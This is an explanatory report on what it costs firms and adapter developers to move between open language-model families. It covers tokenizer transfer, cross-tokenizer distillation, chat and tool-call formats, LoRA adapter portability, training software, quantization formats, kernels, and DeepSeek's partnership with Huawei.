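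Singh and colleagues moved Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen2's tokenizer. They converted the original model's token probabilities into probabilities for single bytes, which all tokenizers share, and temporarily added a part to the altered model that predicts bytes too. They compared this with a simpler method, MinED, which pairs each token with the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary.

Liquid AI had an easier task because it was extending its own tokenizer. It kept the old merge rules and added new ones, so every new token was an exact combination of old tokens, and the average of their embedding rows was a good starting point for the new token's row. Even so, the model's average score on eight tests initially fell by 5.8 points. Training only the new rows on 600 billion tokens recovered 4.8 points, and then training the whole model on another 400 billion raised the score above the original.

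In the table below, the multiple-choice tests only require a model to rank the given options, while the tests in the last column require it to write an answer.

| Change | Source | Multiple choice, before and after | Written answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B to Llama 3's tokenizer, no training | Goddard and Neto | 64.52 → 62.22 | School maths: 55.88 → 14.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Mistral NeMo's tokenizer, no training | Goddard and Neto | 71.96 → 70.64 | School maths: 82.64 → 78.01 |
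| Gemma 3 12B, extended for Ukrainian | Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl | 78.18 → 77.27 | Translation and summaries: 12.68 → 11.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen2's tokenizer, byte-level method | Singh and colleagues | 60.50 → 58.29 | Following instructions: 66.31 → 30.58 |
| The same change, MinED | Singh and colleagues | 60.50 → 58.20 | Following instructions: 66.31 → 62.83 |
| LFM2, extended by its developer | Smith and colleagues | 63.0 → 64.7 | Competition maths: 49.2 → 61.8 |

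Multiple-choice scores hardly changed, but two of the models became much worse at writing answers. Goddard and Neto traced Mistral NeMo's decline to a difference in how tokenizers split numbers. Its own tokenizer splits 1234 into four digits, whereas Llama 3's produces "123" and "4". The model had never seen tokens like "123", and it often gave single-digit answers to problems that needed longer ones. Swapping tokenizers between Qwen 2.5 and Mistral NeMo, which both split numbers into single digits, did little harm.

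The Gemma average also hides a drop in scores for translating long documents from English into Ukrainian, from 14.36 to 8.70. This matters a great deal if the aim is a model that writes Ukrainian, but scores on a different test of translation into Ukrainian improved, so the evidence is mixed. The same method did more harm to smaller models. Averaged over Arabic, German, Japanese and Swahili, Qwen 3 4B's scores fell from 61.09 to 54.00 on multiple choice and from 13.41 to 8.93 on translation and summaries.

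Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Liquid AI's gains probably come from the extra training. In one failed attempt, they used mostly English text in the final stage, and the model scored 27.0 instead of 61.8 in competition maths, although its multiple-choice score was slightly higher. An adapter developer who ran only multiple-choice tests could release a badly damaged model without noticing.

Switching a model to another model's tokenizer doesn't give it that model's knowledge. After Llama 3.2 3B was switched to Qwen2's tokenizer, its score on Chinese exam questions fell by 7 to 9 points under every method Singh and colleagues tried.

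### Learning from a model with a different tokenizer

Many adapter developers want to keep their current model and have it learn from a better teacher model in another family, which they can do without a new tokenizer. The method, cross-tokenizer distillation, improved quickly in 2025 and 2026.

The basic difficulty is finding something that both the teacher and the student assign a probability to. In *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025) compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same stretch of text, even if they split it into different numbers of tokens. This method is widely applicable, but it discards the teacher's probabilities for other possible continuations.

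Another method, GOLD, keeps more of that information by matching tokens that are spelled identically. It then pairs the leftover tokens by how probable they are, whatever their meaning. Sreenivas and colleagues at Nvidia found that this pairing can do serious harm. Llama has 1,100 tokens for two- and three-digit numbers and Qwen3 has none, so all of them were left over, and the student learned in training to avoid them. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.56 on school maths after learning from Qwen3 this way, compared with 10.25 after the same amount of training without a teacher.

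Linking each such token to its parts, for instance "201" to 2, 0 and 1, solved this. The score rose to 15.54, higher than the 12.89 the student reached with a Llama teacher. Each training step took 26.6% longer than in ordinary distillation.

In later experiments by Yang and colleagues, an overlapping team, GOLD did less damage with the same pair of models, so the size of the failure depends on the details of the training. Their newer method also matches alternative continuations, such as the numbers from 120 to 129 when the text contains 120. They report these averages over five tests for Llama 3.2 1B:

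| Teacher | Teacher's own average | Student's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, same tokenizer | 39.59 | 30.99 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.94 | 33.84 |
| Phi-4-mini | 60.25 | 35.84 |

The Qwen and Phi teachers were far stronger than the Llama teacher, so the comparison shows that a better teacher can more than make up for a different tokenizer, not that the tokenizer difference is harmless. This is the more useful result for adapter developers, who in practice choose between a weaker teacher in the same family and a stronger one outside it.

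Llama and Qwen are a favourable pair for distillation between models with different tokenizers. When Yang and colleagues aligned the two tokenizers' output for the same text, 98.17% of the matching pieces were a single token in both. The figure for Gemma and Qwen was 90.55%, and a Gemma student gained less from the same Qwen teacher than a Llama student did.

Distillation can therefore keep improving an older model after its developer loses interest, but the gains are limited. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.22 to 58.98 on four tests after distillation from a 14-billion-parameter Phi teacher, though the additional training alone accounted for 7.33 points of that gain. The teacher scored 73.88. A user who needs the teacher's level of performance would still have to run the larger model or wait for a better small one.

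### The cost of leaving a tokenizer

For a firm that uses a model only through text, the tokenizer adds very little work to switching models. The firm must recalculate prices and length limits in the new model's tokens, which can be done in hours.

An adapter developer that wants to keep its own tokenizer in a new model has more work to do. The computing can be quick, from a minute on one chip to a few hours. Finding out what the change has broken is likely to take more effort, because the damage shows up in maths, translation or instruction following and not in the quickest tests. Restoring quality across many languages at once may take training on the scale of Liquid AI's trillion tokens.

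Users must repeat this work whenever they move to a model family with a different tokenizer. Those who stay with one developer may have to repeat it too, because developers change their own tokenizers. Meta went from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to about 128,000 in Llama 3, and Liquid AI doubled its vocabulary between LFM2 and LFM2.5. Users who had built draft models or merges on the old vocabularies had to start again.

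Dependence on a tokenizer or prompt format gives the original developer little power to raise prices. Tokenizer files are public, so a rival can adopt a popular vocabulary, just as any typewriter maker could use the QWERTY layout. The developer has more power over which languages work well. Speakers of a neglected language can repair some of the harm at their own expense, but the next release may undo the repair.

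### Chat templates, tool calls and interfaces

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show where each message begins and ends. The markers are tokens with their own rows in the embedding table, and the model learns what they mean in post-training. Model families use different markers. A model given the wrong ones will still answer, but often less well, and the user sees no error message.

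Developers now usually publish a chat template with the tokenizer. The template is a short program that takes a plain list of messages and inserts the right markers. Inference engines such as vLLM run it automatically, so most users never see the markers.

Some of these formats have lasted much longer than the models they were made for. OpenAI published a format called ChatML in March 2023, when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to programmers. Alibaba adopted ChatML's markers for Qwen and was still using them in Qwen3 two years later. OpenAI chose a different format, Harmony, for the open models it released in August 2025.

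Tool calls have a similar history. A model that can search the web or run code must write its requests in a format that the surrounding software recognises. In 2024 Nous Research, which is known for fine-tuning other developers' models, released Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Mistral 7B that writes tool calls as structured data between a pair of tags. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which come from a much larger original developer, followed this convention, and vLLM reads their calls with a component still named after Hermes. Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Kimi models have their own formats, for which vLLM has separate components.

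A common interface hides most of the differences between these formats. vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp all accept requests in the form that OpenAI introduced for its chat models, and so do the hosted services of DeepSeek and Alibaba. A program sends a list of messages and descriptions of the available tools. The engine applies the model's template, runs the model and translates any tool call back into the common form. A programmer can often try another model by changing only the web address and model name.

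Moving to this interface takes some work, but a firm does not have to repeat it when it later changes models. Training data also needs converting at most once. A firm that stored its examples with Llama's markers already inserted has to convert them to plain lists of messages, which it can then prepare for any model family.

Some work does recur, because two models that accept the same request may respond to it differently. One may call a tool where the other answers from memory, or make several calls at once when the program is written to handle one. The firm has to test for these differences and adjust its prompts with each new model, including a new version from the same developer.

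OpenAI has little control over the copies of its interface. It introduced a newer interface, the Responses API, in 2025, but engines and rival hosts could keep supporting the old one for as long as their users wanted it. The common format also lets developers move software from OpenAI's models to an open model with few changes, and move it back just as easily.

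## Fine-tunes, adapters and training software

A common interface does little to help a firm switch models once it has fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and those changes work only with the model the firm started from. To get the same specialised behaviour from another model, the firm has to train that model too.

### How a LoRA adapter works

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model, but this takes a lot of memory and produces another full-sized model for each task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less memory and storage because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

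Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces one of these matrices, *W*, with

*W* + *BA*.

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, *B* has *m* rows but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so a program can add it to *W*. The number *r* is the adapter's rank, typically 16 to 64.

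Suppose *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. At rank 16, the adapter has 16 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 65,536 weights for that matrix, about 1.6% as many. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applied a rank-16 adapter throughout Qwen3-1.7B. The adapter had 17.4 million parameters, about 1% of the model's total, and took up 35 MB. One copy of a base model can work with many such adapters, for example one per customer.

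An adapter is small because it is only a correction to a particular model. For an input *x*, it adds *B*(*Ax*) to the layer's original output, *Wx*. *A* measures how strongly certain patterns appear in *x*, and *B* determines what to add in response. Another model may have layers of the same size, but its earlier layers turn the same sentence into different numbers, so the adapter responds to the wrong patterns.

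Chen and colleagues measured this with 19 people who had tagged films, training an adapter for each person to predict which of 15 tags that person would choose. On Qwen3-4B, the adapters were right 58.9% of the time. When the researchers copied them to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an update with the same layers and vocabulary, accuracy fell to 51.6%. An adapter trained on other people's choices scored 44.5% on the updated model, so the copies kept about half of the benefit of personalisation. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that old adapters also lost accuracy on updated versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but still did better than no adapter.

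An adapter trained on one generation of a model family usually won't load on the next. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers where Qwen3-1.7B has 28, and three-quarters of the newer model's layers use a different mechanism. Someone who upgrades from one to the other therefore loses the adapter, as they would by switching to Llama.

According to Apple's documentation, each adapter likewise works with only one version of the model on its phones. Apple chose when to change that model, and did so at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. A firm with an unchanged copy of an open model can keep using its adapter until it wants a better base model.

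### What carries over to a new model

The firm keeps its training examples, which are often the most expensive part of a fine-tune. It also keeps its evaluation set, the questions and expected answers it uses to test a model. Its training scripts need small edits because layer names and functions differ between models. Chen and colleagues, for instance, had to attach adapters to additional parts of Qwen3.5.

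The firm must train new weights, adjust its prompts and run all its tests again. Even if the new model's average score is good, it may make different mistakes. When Chen and colleagues retrained the film adapters for three newer models, average accuracy rose slightly, but the new models wrongly answered 15–21% of the questions that the old ones had got right. A customer who relied on one of those answers would notice the error. Some of the change is probably random, since two identical training runs could differ by 2 to 3 points in accuracy.

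Safety checks don't carry over from one model to another either. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab compared its open model, Inkling, with other open models on FORTRESS, a test that includes harmful requests about weapons and violence. Inkling scored 78.0%, Kimi K2.5 54.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%. A firm that moved from Inkling to DeepSeek without repeating its checks could end up with a far more permissive product. Fine-tuning may also change how a model handles such requests, and Thinking Machines says it is still studying this.

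Firms that don't have the training data are in a much worse position. They may have deleted it to protect customers' privacy. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, 2024) points out that a cloud company hosting adapters for clients may never have been allowed to store it. Such firms need a way to move the fine-tune itself.

### Moving a fine-tune without the original data

The simplest method is subtraction. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the weights of a fine-tuned model, subtracted those of its base model and added the difference to a newer base model:

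new fine-tune ≈ new base + (old fine-tune − old base).

This requires no training. They took the difference in weights between the plain Llama 3.0 8B and the version Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions, and added it to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Llama 3.1 base model | With Llama 3.0's fine-tuning added | Meta's own fine-tune of Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
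| School maths | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition maths | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| General knowledge | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

The new model followed instructions very well, but in competition maths it scored close to the old fine-tuned model's 28.8. The method carried over the effects of the old fine-tuning but few of Meta's later improvements.

The same method can transfer outsiders' fine-tunes to a newer version of a model. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, then added each set of weight changes to Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3.1. On a general knowledge test, the Turkish score rose from 27.7 to 43.2 and the Malagasy score from 27.6 to 32.3. In Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 was already better than their fine-tuned Llama 3.0, the score fell slightly.

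Subtraction works only if the two models have the same shape and similar weights. Lin and colleagues tested this on snapshots of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in training. When they moved a fine-tune between two late snapshots, the school maths score rose from 65.5 to 77.1, slightly better than with direct fine-tuning. When they moved one from an early snapshot to the last, the score fell from 65.5 to 19.6. The method can therefore save work on a minor update, but a new generation of models is likely to be too different.

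Moving an adapter to another model family is harder because the weight matrices differ in size as well as content. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao et al., 2025) finds the main directions in each model's weights, aligns them and projects the adapter from one set to the other. This takes 20 minutes on a single chip and needs no data. For adapters moved between small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the paper reports an average gain of 0.85% over the unadapted model, compared with 0.98% for adapters trained directly on that model.

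That evidence is weaker than it sounds. The 16 results in their main table average 0.67% for transferred adapters and 1.32% for trained ones, a much wider gap. On many of the tests, direct training barely helped, so there was little to transfer. Training helped most when Llama 3.2 3B had to choose sensible endings for short passages, raising its accuracy from 56.6% to 60.9%, but the transferred adapter reached only 56.7%.

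Chen and colleagues got worse results with LoRASuite, another method of this kind. They wrote their own version because the published code did not cover their models, and used it to move the film adapters from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. Accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for Phi-4-mini with no adapter.

*LoRA-X*, from 2025, restricts an adapter during training so that it will be easier to move to another model later. However, its examples are image generators, and the method can't help someone whose adapter already exists.

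Using the old model as a teacher has worked much better. Chen and colleagues ran the old model on film descriptions that the user had kept without the tags, and recorded the probability it gave each tag. They then trained a new adapter to reproduce those probabilities. Because this method compares the two models on tags rather than tokens, their vocabularies don't have to match.

| Accuracy in film tagging, % | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
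|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model with general adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| New model, retrained on the user's own tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| New model, taught by the old one on the user's stored descriptions | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| New model, taught by the old one on public descriptions | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |

The old model could pass on most of what it had learned even when the user had kept no data. On a phone, the move to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes with stored descriptions and used a fifth of the battery. The method did less well at writing headlines, where retraining on the user's own examples gave better results.

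These upgrades all stayed within a model family. Wang reports moving adapters within and between families without losing performance. The method generates artificial examples that resemble the original training data and trains a new adapter on them. But Xia and colleagues say that the artificial examples may not match the real ones and that the training takes about as long as the original fine-tune did.

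Open weights help here because the user can keep the teacher model. A firm with a saved copy can run its old model whenever it decides to switch models, whereas a customer of a closed service may lose access when the provider retires a version.

### The price of a migration

In a worked example Thinking Machines published in November 2026, its newer model, Inkling 2 Small, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B without human help. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own mistakes. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), and the fine-tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower than the base model's. Lower prediction error does not guarantee a useful product. Thinking Machines also sells fine-tuning, so it had a reason to choose a cheap example.

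The table below estimates the cost to a firm of moving five fine-tuned models of this size to another model family. Only the price of computing comes from a source. The hours and the staff cost of $100 an hour are assumptions.

| Work | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training five models | $426 each, from the published example | $2,130 |
| Adjusting prompts and scripts | 20 hours per model, assumed | $10,000 |
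| Testing and correcting errors | 40 hours per model, assumed | $20,000 |
| Repeating safety checks | 60 hours in total, assumed | $6,000 |
| Total | | $38,130 |

Computing makes up about 6% of the total. Models ten times larger might cost ten times as much to train, or $21,300, which is still less than the staff time. If the firm lost its data and had to pay for 5,000 new examples per model at an assumed $2 each, it would spend another $50,000.

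The firm would also face most of this cost if it moved to the next generation of the same family, because that would require new adapters, tests and safety checks too. If staying in the family halved the work on prompts and scripts, the upgrade would cost $33,130, which is $5,000 less than switching. Under the switching rule, the firm should then leave if the rival is worth over $5,000 more to it than the upgrade.

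If subtraction works after a minor update, the firm can skip the training and perhaps much of the work on prompts, which makes staying with the same developer considerably cheaper. Adapter developers therefore have more reason to stay with a developer that releases frequent small updates than with one that redesigns its model each time.

### Who controls the training software

Adapter developers rarely write their training software from scratch. These five open-source packages are among the most widely used:

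| Package | Who maintains it | What it is for | Models it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Hugging Face | Loading and training models through common code | Hundreds of designs |
| TRL | Hugging Face | Post-training, including reinforcement learning | Most text models in Transformers |
| verl | A wider community, after ByteDance's Seed team started it | Large-scale reinforcement learning | Major families, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek |
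| LLaMA-Factory | Yaowei Zheng, who began it at Beihang University, and other contributors | Fine-tuning with little or no programming | More than 100 models |
| Unsloth | Unsloth AI, the start-up of brothers Daniel and Michael Han | Faster fine-tuning with less memory | Major families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral |

Despite its name, LLaMA-Factory works with Qwen, Mistral and many other model families. ByteDance and Hugging Face train their own models, but their packages also support other developers' models. If a maintainer began to favour its own models, others could copy the code and continue developing it themselves.

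The release of a new model family is a good test of whether this software favours established ones. Inkling had no existing users in July 2026, and its design is unusual, for example in how it records each token's position. Yet Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists support from the first day in Transformers and the main inference engines. Thinking Machines had worked with several maintainers beforehand, including Unsloth. A small developer with an unusual design and no such partners might wait longer. Users face a lower barrier because they can switch between supported families without learning a new package.

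The settings inside a training script are less portable than the script itself. They include the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, and the number of passes through the data. Chen and colleagues got useful adapters from Qwen and Phi models with the same basic settings. But when they searched for the best way to retrain, the best number of passes was eight for Qwen3.5-2B and two for Qwen3.5-4B, a model from the same family. 智东西 reports that Inkling 2 Small needed 75 steps of reinforcement learning on an investment-analysis task to match what its predecessor had achieved in 200. Some reinforcement-learning recipes that work well on Qwen do little for other model families. Users will probably need to adjust their settings for each new model, even one from the same developer.

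Learning Transformers or TRL creates dependence on the shared software stack rather than on a model developer. Hugging Face gains the most influence from this dependence because so many other tools load models through its code. It can decide which designs to support first, but it can't easily charge for software that anyone may copy.

A hosted training service can tie users more closely to its provider. Thinking Machines runs one called Tinker, where a customer writes a short script and the service spreads the work over many chips. Tinker supports several model families, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had added Kimi K2. But customers who fine-tuned Inkling there could take the result to other hosts, such as Together AI and Fireworks.

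Customers could not download their fine-tuned versions of Inkling 2 Small when the model first appeared. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the weights would stay closed while outside experts finished testing the model's safety. The company planned to release the weights, and let customers download their fine-tuned versions, a week later. Until then, a customer who owned the training data and had paid for the training could run the result only on Tinker.

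### Learning from another lab's model

A lab can train its own weights from scratch and still rely on another lab's model for training data. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reported in July 2026 that Thinking Machines had used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to train Inkling.

Thinking Machines Lab confirms this in its announcement. It first trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then began post-training by having the model imitate answers that Kimi K2.5 and other open models had generated. This stage used a small fraction of the computing power. Most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks and learned from the results.

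The teachers probably mattered more than the amount of computing suggests. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it makes little progress on tasks that a model almost never completes. A model that first learns to imitate a capable one can complete some of these tasks, which gives reinforcement learning successes to build on. A new lab without a good model of its own can use somebody else's open model for this first step.

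Inkling and its teacher differ by almost 24 points on FORTRESS, which suggests that Inkling is not a copy of its teacher. Generated text can still pass on a teacher's habits and opinions, but that is separate from whether the lab could continue its work without the teacher.

This gives Moonshot little power over Thinking Machines. Inkling runs without Kimi, and Moonshot can't take back the Kimi K2.5 weights it published. Thinking Machines also used more than one teacher model, and another strong open model could probably have replaced Kimi if it had been unavailable.

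Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the company trained an early version of that smaller model partly with Inkling as the teacher, so it did not need an outside teacher for all of its later training. It used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities guide the corrections. After two more weeks of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the finished Inkling-Small did better than Inkling in reasoning and programming but had less factual knowledge.

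SiliconANGLE (2026) described Inkling as an apparent attempt to give Western companies an alternative to cheap Chinese models. It can be one even though its training data is partly Chinese, because a company that adopts Inkling needs nothing further from Moonshot. Labs trying to catch up depend more on new releases, because a teacher model is useful only while it can do something the student can't. These labs benefit from each stronger open model and would lose that help if the leading developers stopped publishing new ones.

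## Chips, number formats and inference code

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines needs suitable chips and software written for those chips. The model's developer can make some chips a better choice than others through the weights' number format, the model's design, the low-level code it publishes and the chipmakers it works with before release. DeepSeek, for example, has adapted its recent models to Huawei's Ascend chips.

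### Number formats and memory

Developers can store each of a model's weights with fewer bits (binary digits), which is called quantization. This saves memory and can speed up the model, but makes each weight less exact.

A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, so 4-bit formats divide the weights into small blocks and store a scale for each block. Suppose a weight is 0.05 and its block has a scale of 1/64. Dividing the weight by the scale gives 3.2, and the nearest value the format allows is 3. The model therefore uses 3/64, or about 0.047, in place of 0.05.

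V4 Pro, the larger of two models that DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they would take up 3.2 terabytes. The table also shows how many chips with 128 gigabytes of memory would be needed to hold them. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI.

| Format | Memory for the weights | 128 GB chips needed | Chips that handle the format natively |
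|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.2 TB | 25 | Nvidia H200 and Blackwell, AMD MI355X, Huawei Ascend 910C and 950 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 1.6 TB | 13 | Nvidia H200 and Blackwell, AMD MI355X, Ascend 950 |
| 4-bit (FP4) | 0.8 TB | 7 | Nvidia Blackwell, AMD MI355X, Ascend 950 |

These counts leave no room for users' conversations, so a real service needs more chips.

A chip handles a format natively if its circuits can multiply numbers in that format directly. Other chips can store the weights in it and expand them before each multiplication, which saves memory but not calculation. This helps owners of older chips. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough for a 4-bit copy of V4 Pro but not an 8-bit one. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's previous generation, can't calculate in FP8, so its users convert models to 8-bit whole numbers.

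DeepSeek published V4 Pro in a mixture of FP4 and FP8. The 4-bit part uses MXFP4, a format that stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights. That adds a quarter of a bit per weight, so 1.6 trillion weights would take up 0.85 terabytes in this format.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models also use MXFP4. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100. MXFP4 suits Nvidia's newest chips, but it is an open standard that AMD, Intel and others helped to write, and AMD's MI355X and Huawei's Ascend 950 also support it.

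Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 models are tied more closely to its chips. Nvidia trained the larger ones in NVFP4, its 4-bit format, which only Blackwell and later Nvidia chips handle natively. But it also published Nemotron 3 Super in 8-bit and 16-bit versions, which run on other chips but need more memory.

The published format therefore creates little dependence. Anyone can convert open weights to another format, and Nvidia said at V4's launch that it expected to make the model faster with NVFP4. Most of the effort goes into checking that the converted model still works well, which users must repeat for each new version.

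### Attention, experts and kernels

A model's design can tie it more strongly to particular chips if it requires new kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular type of chip. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia chips mainly with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN and AMD's is ROCm. A model made of familiar parts can use existing kernels, but an unusual part runs slowly or not at all on a chip until somebody writes a kernel for it.

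V4 uses an unusual form of attention, the mechanism by which a model refers back to earlier text. Models normally store a set of numbers for every earlier token, and in a long document this cache can fill much of a chip's memory. Some of V4's layers merge the entries for every four tokens and look up only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge the entries for every 128 tokens. Nvidia says V4's cache takes up 90% less memory than that of its predecessor, V3.2. But the software has to manage entries of several sizes, which existing cache code was not written to do.

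V4 Pro also divides most of its weights among many "experts", groups of weights that each handle only some of the tokens. It uses 49 billion weights for each token, about 3% of the total. The experts are spread over many chips, so the chips must exchange data at every layer. DeepSeek calculated that overlapping this exchange with other work could make the expert layers of V4 Flash, the smaller model, up to 1.92 times as fast. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) infer that simple code would spend close to half its time on communication. This is consistent with DeepSeek's figure, since 1 − 1/1.92 is 48%.

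This design favours systems with fast links between many chips. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack, while its ordinary B200 servers connect eight.

Kernels must also suit the details of each chip. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, measured how long an Ascend 950PR took to read from memory as they split the work into more pieces. It took 182 nanoseconds with 56 pieces and 391 with 64. The chip they tested has 56 cores of the relevant kind, so the last eight pieces probably had to wait for a second round. Huawei sells variants with different numbers of cores, so the best way to divide the work can change even within one product line.

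Most users leave all this to an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang. The engine groups requests from different users, manages the cache and chooses the kernels. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page of instructions for running the model, lists more than a dozen settings, including three that name DeepSeek V4. A user who moves to another model must change these settings but can keep the engine and the applications that rely on it.

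### DeepSeek's work with Huawei

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025) reports that Huawei's engineers immediately published instructions for running it on Ascend chips, and that the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Hygon also adapted their software. DeepSeek published kernels in both CUDA and TileLang, an open-source language for kernels that can run on different makes of chip. vLLM (2025) supported the model on Nvidia chips from the first day.

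DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Within hours, Huawei said that its whole line of Ascend supernodes, which are large groups of linked chips, could run it. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the two companies had worked together before the release. Although the software was ready, there weren't yet enough chips to run it on, and DeepSeek warned that it could serve only limited traffic until Huawei shipped its Ascend 950PR supernodes in large numbers in the second half of the year.

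On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main programming tools, including libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) adds that the two companies had jointly developed a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips.

DeepSeek then published DeepInfer, the inference engine behind its own service. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) dates the first release to 20 October. On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses to run its public service for V4.1 Flash, a newer small model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the licence is Apache 2.0, which lets others copy and change the code, and that DeepInfer also runs on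 Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

DeepInfer is still a narrow product. Chu (2026) reports in the Chinese state-run Global Times (*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*) that the public release supports V4.1 Flash and offers offline inference, which processes prepared batches of text rather than live requests. A company that wants to run Qwen on Ascend chips could borrow parts of the code but would have to adapt them.

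Shan and Patel describe the partnership between Huawei and DeepSeek as an exchange. Huawei has chips but no leading AI lab to show how well they work, while DeepSeek has strong models but can't buy all the computing power it needs. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

### Whether DeepSeek shut out Nvidia and AMD

In February 2026, two unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had not given Nvidia or AMD the early access to V4 that chipmakers usually get, but had given Huawei and other Chinese firms a head start of several weeks (The Standard, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond. In the same story, a senior US official alleged that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia Blackwell chips in mainland China.

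Huawei's own account of working with DeepSeek before V4's release supports the claim that Huawei had a head start. The claim about Nvidia and AMD is less certain because it rests on anonymous sources and describes the situation two months before the release. DeepSeek could have given them access later.

The launch offers mixed evidence. Shan and colleagues tested V4 Pro from the day of its release and found that vLLM and SGLang both ran it on Nvidia chips without major problems. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, announced launch-day support for both training and running the model in *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026). Programmers could hardly have written kernels for such an unusual design in a few hours, so the engines' developers probably had some information in advance.

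Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, ran V4 Pro on its default settings for more than a week without crashing, but produced invalid text. One of its kernels could handle only models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, as V4 Flash does, whereas V4 Pro uses 7,168. A built-in check had caught the mismatch, but Nvidia's engineers removed the check without changing the kernel. Shan and colleagues eventually wrote the correction themselves.

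AMD's customers had the worst start. On the MI355X, V4 Pro generated only one or two tokens per second for each user, and it ran only in an 8-bit version that needed about twice the memory of the 4-bit one. Shan and colleagues think the 4-bit version probably failed because AMD's software was less mature, though the poor start would also make sense if AMD had received no early access. If DeepSeek did withhold V4, this caused little trouble for people with Nvidia chips, because they could use independent engines.

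### How performance changed after launch

The same tests show how much speed depended on software. None of these gains required new chips.

| System | At V4 Pro's release | By early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 with vLLM | About 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt | Nearly 500,000 |
| Nvidia B300 with SGLang | Worked from published instructions | About three times as fast, within a week of tuning |
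| AMD MI355X with SGLang | One or two tokens per second for each user | Over 100 times the original throughput |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | No launch-day test, because the testers' machine was down | The fastest system tested, at $0.156 per million output tokens |

The GB300 price assumes 8,000 tokens of input, 1,000 of output and a speed of 50 tokens per second for each user.

AMD achieved most of its improvement by replacing slow general-purpose code with proper kernels. After about a month, the MI355X was faster than Nvidia's older H200 in some settings. But AMD owners still could not spread V4 Pro over several servers with vLLM or SGLang, which Nvidia owners had been able to do almost from the start.

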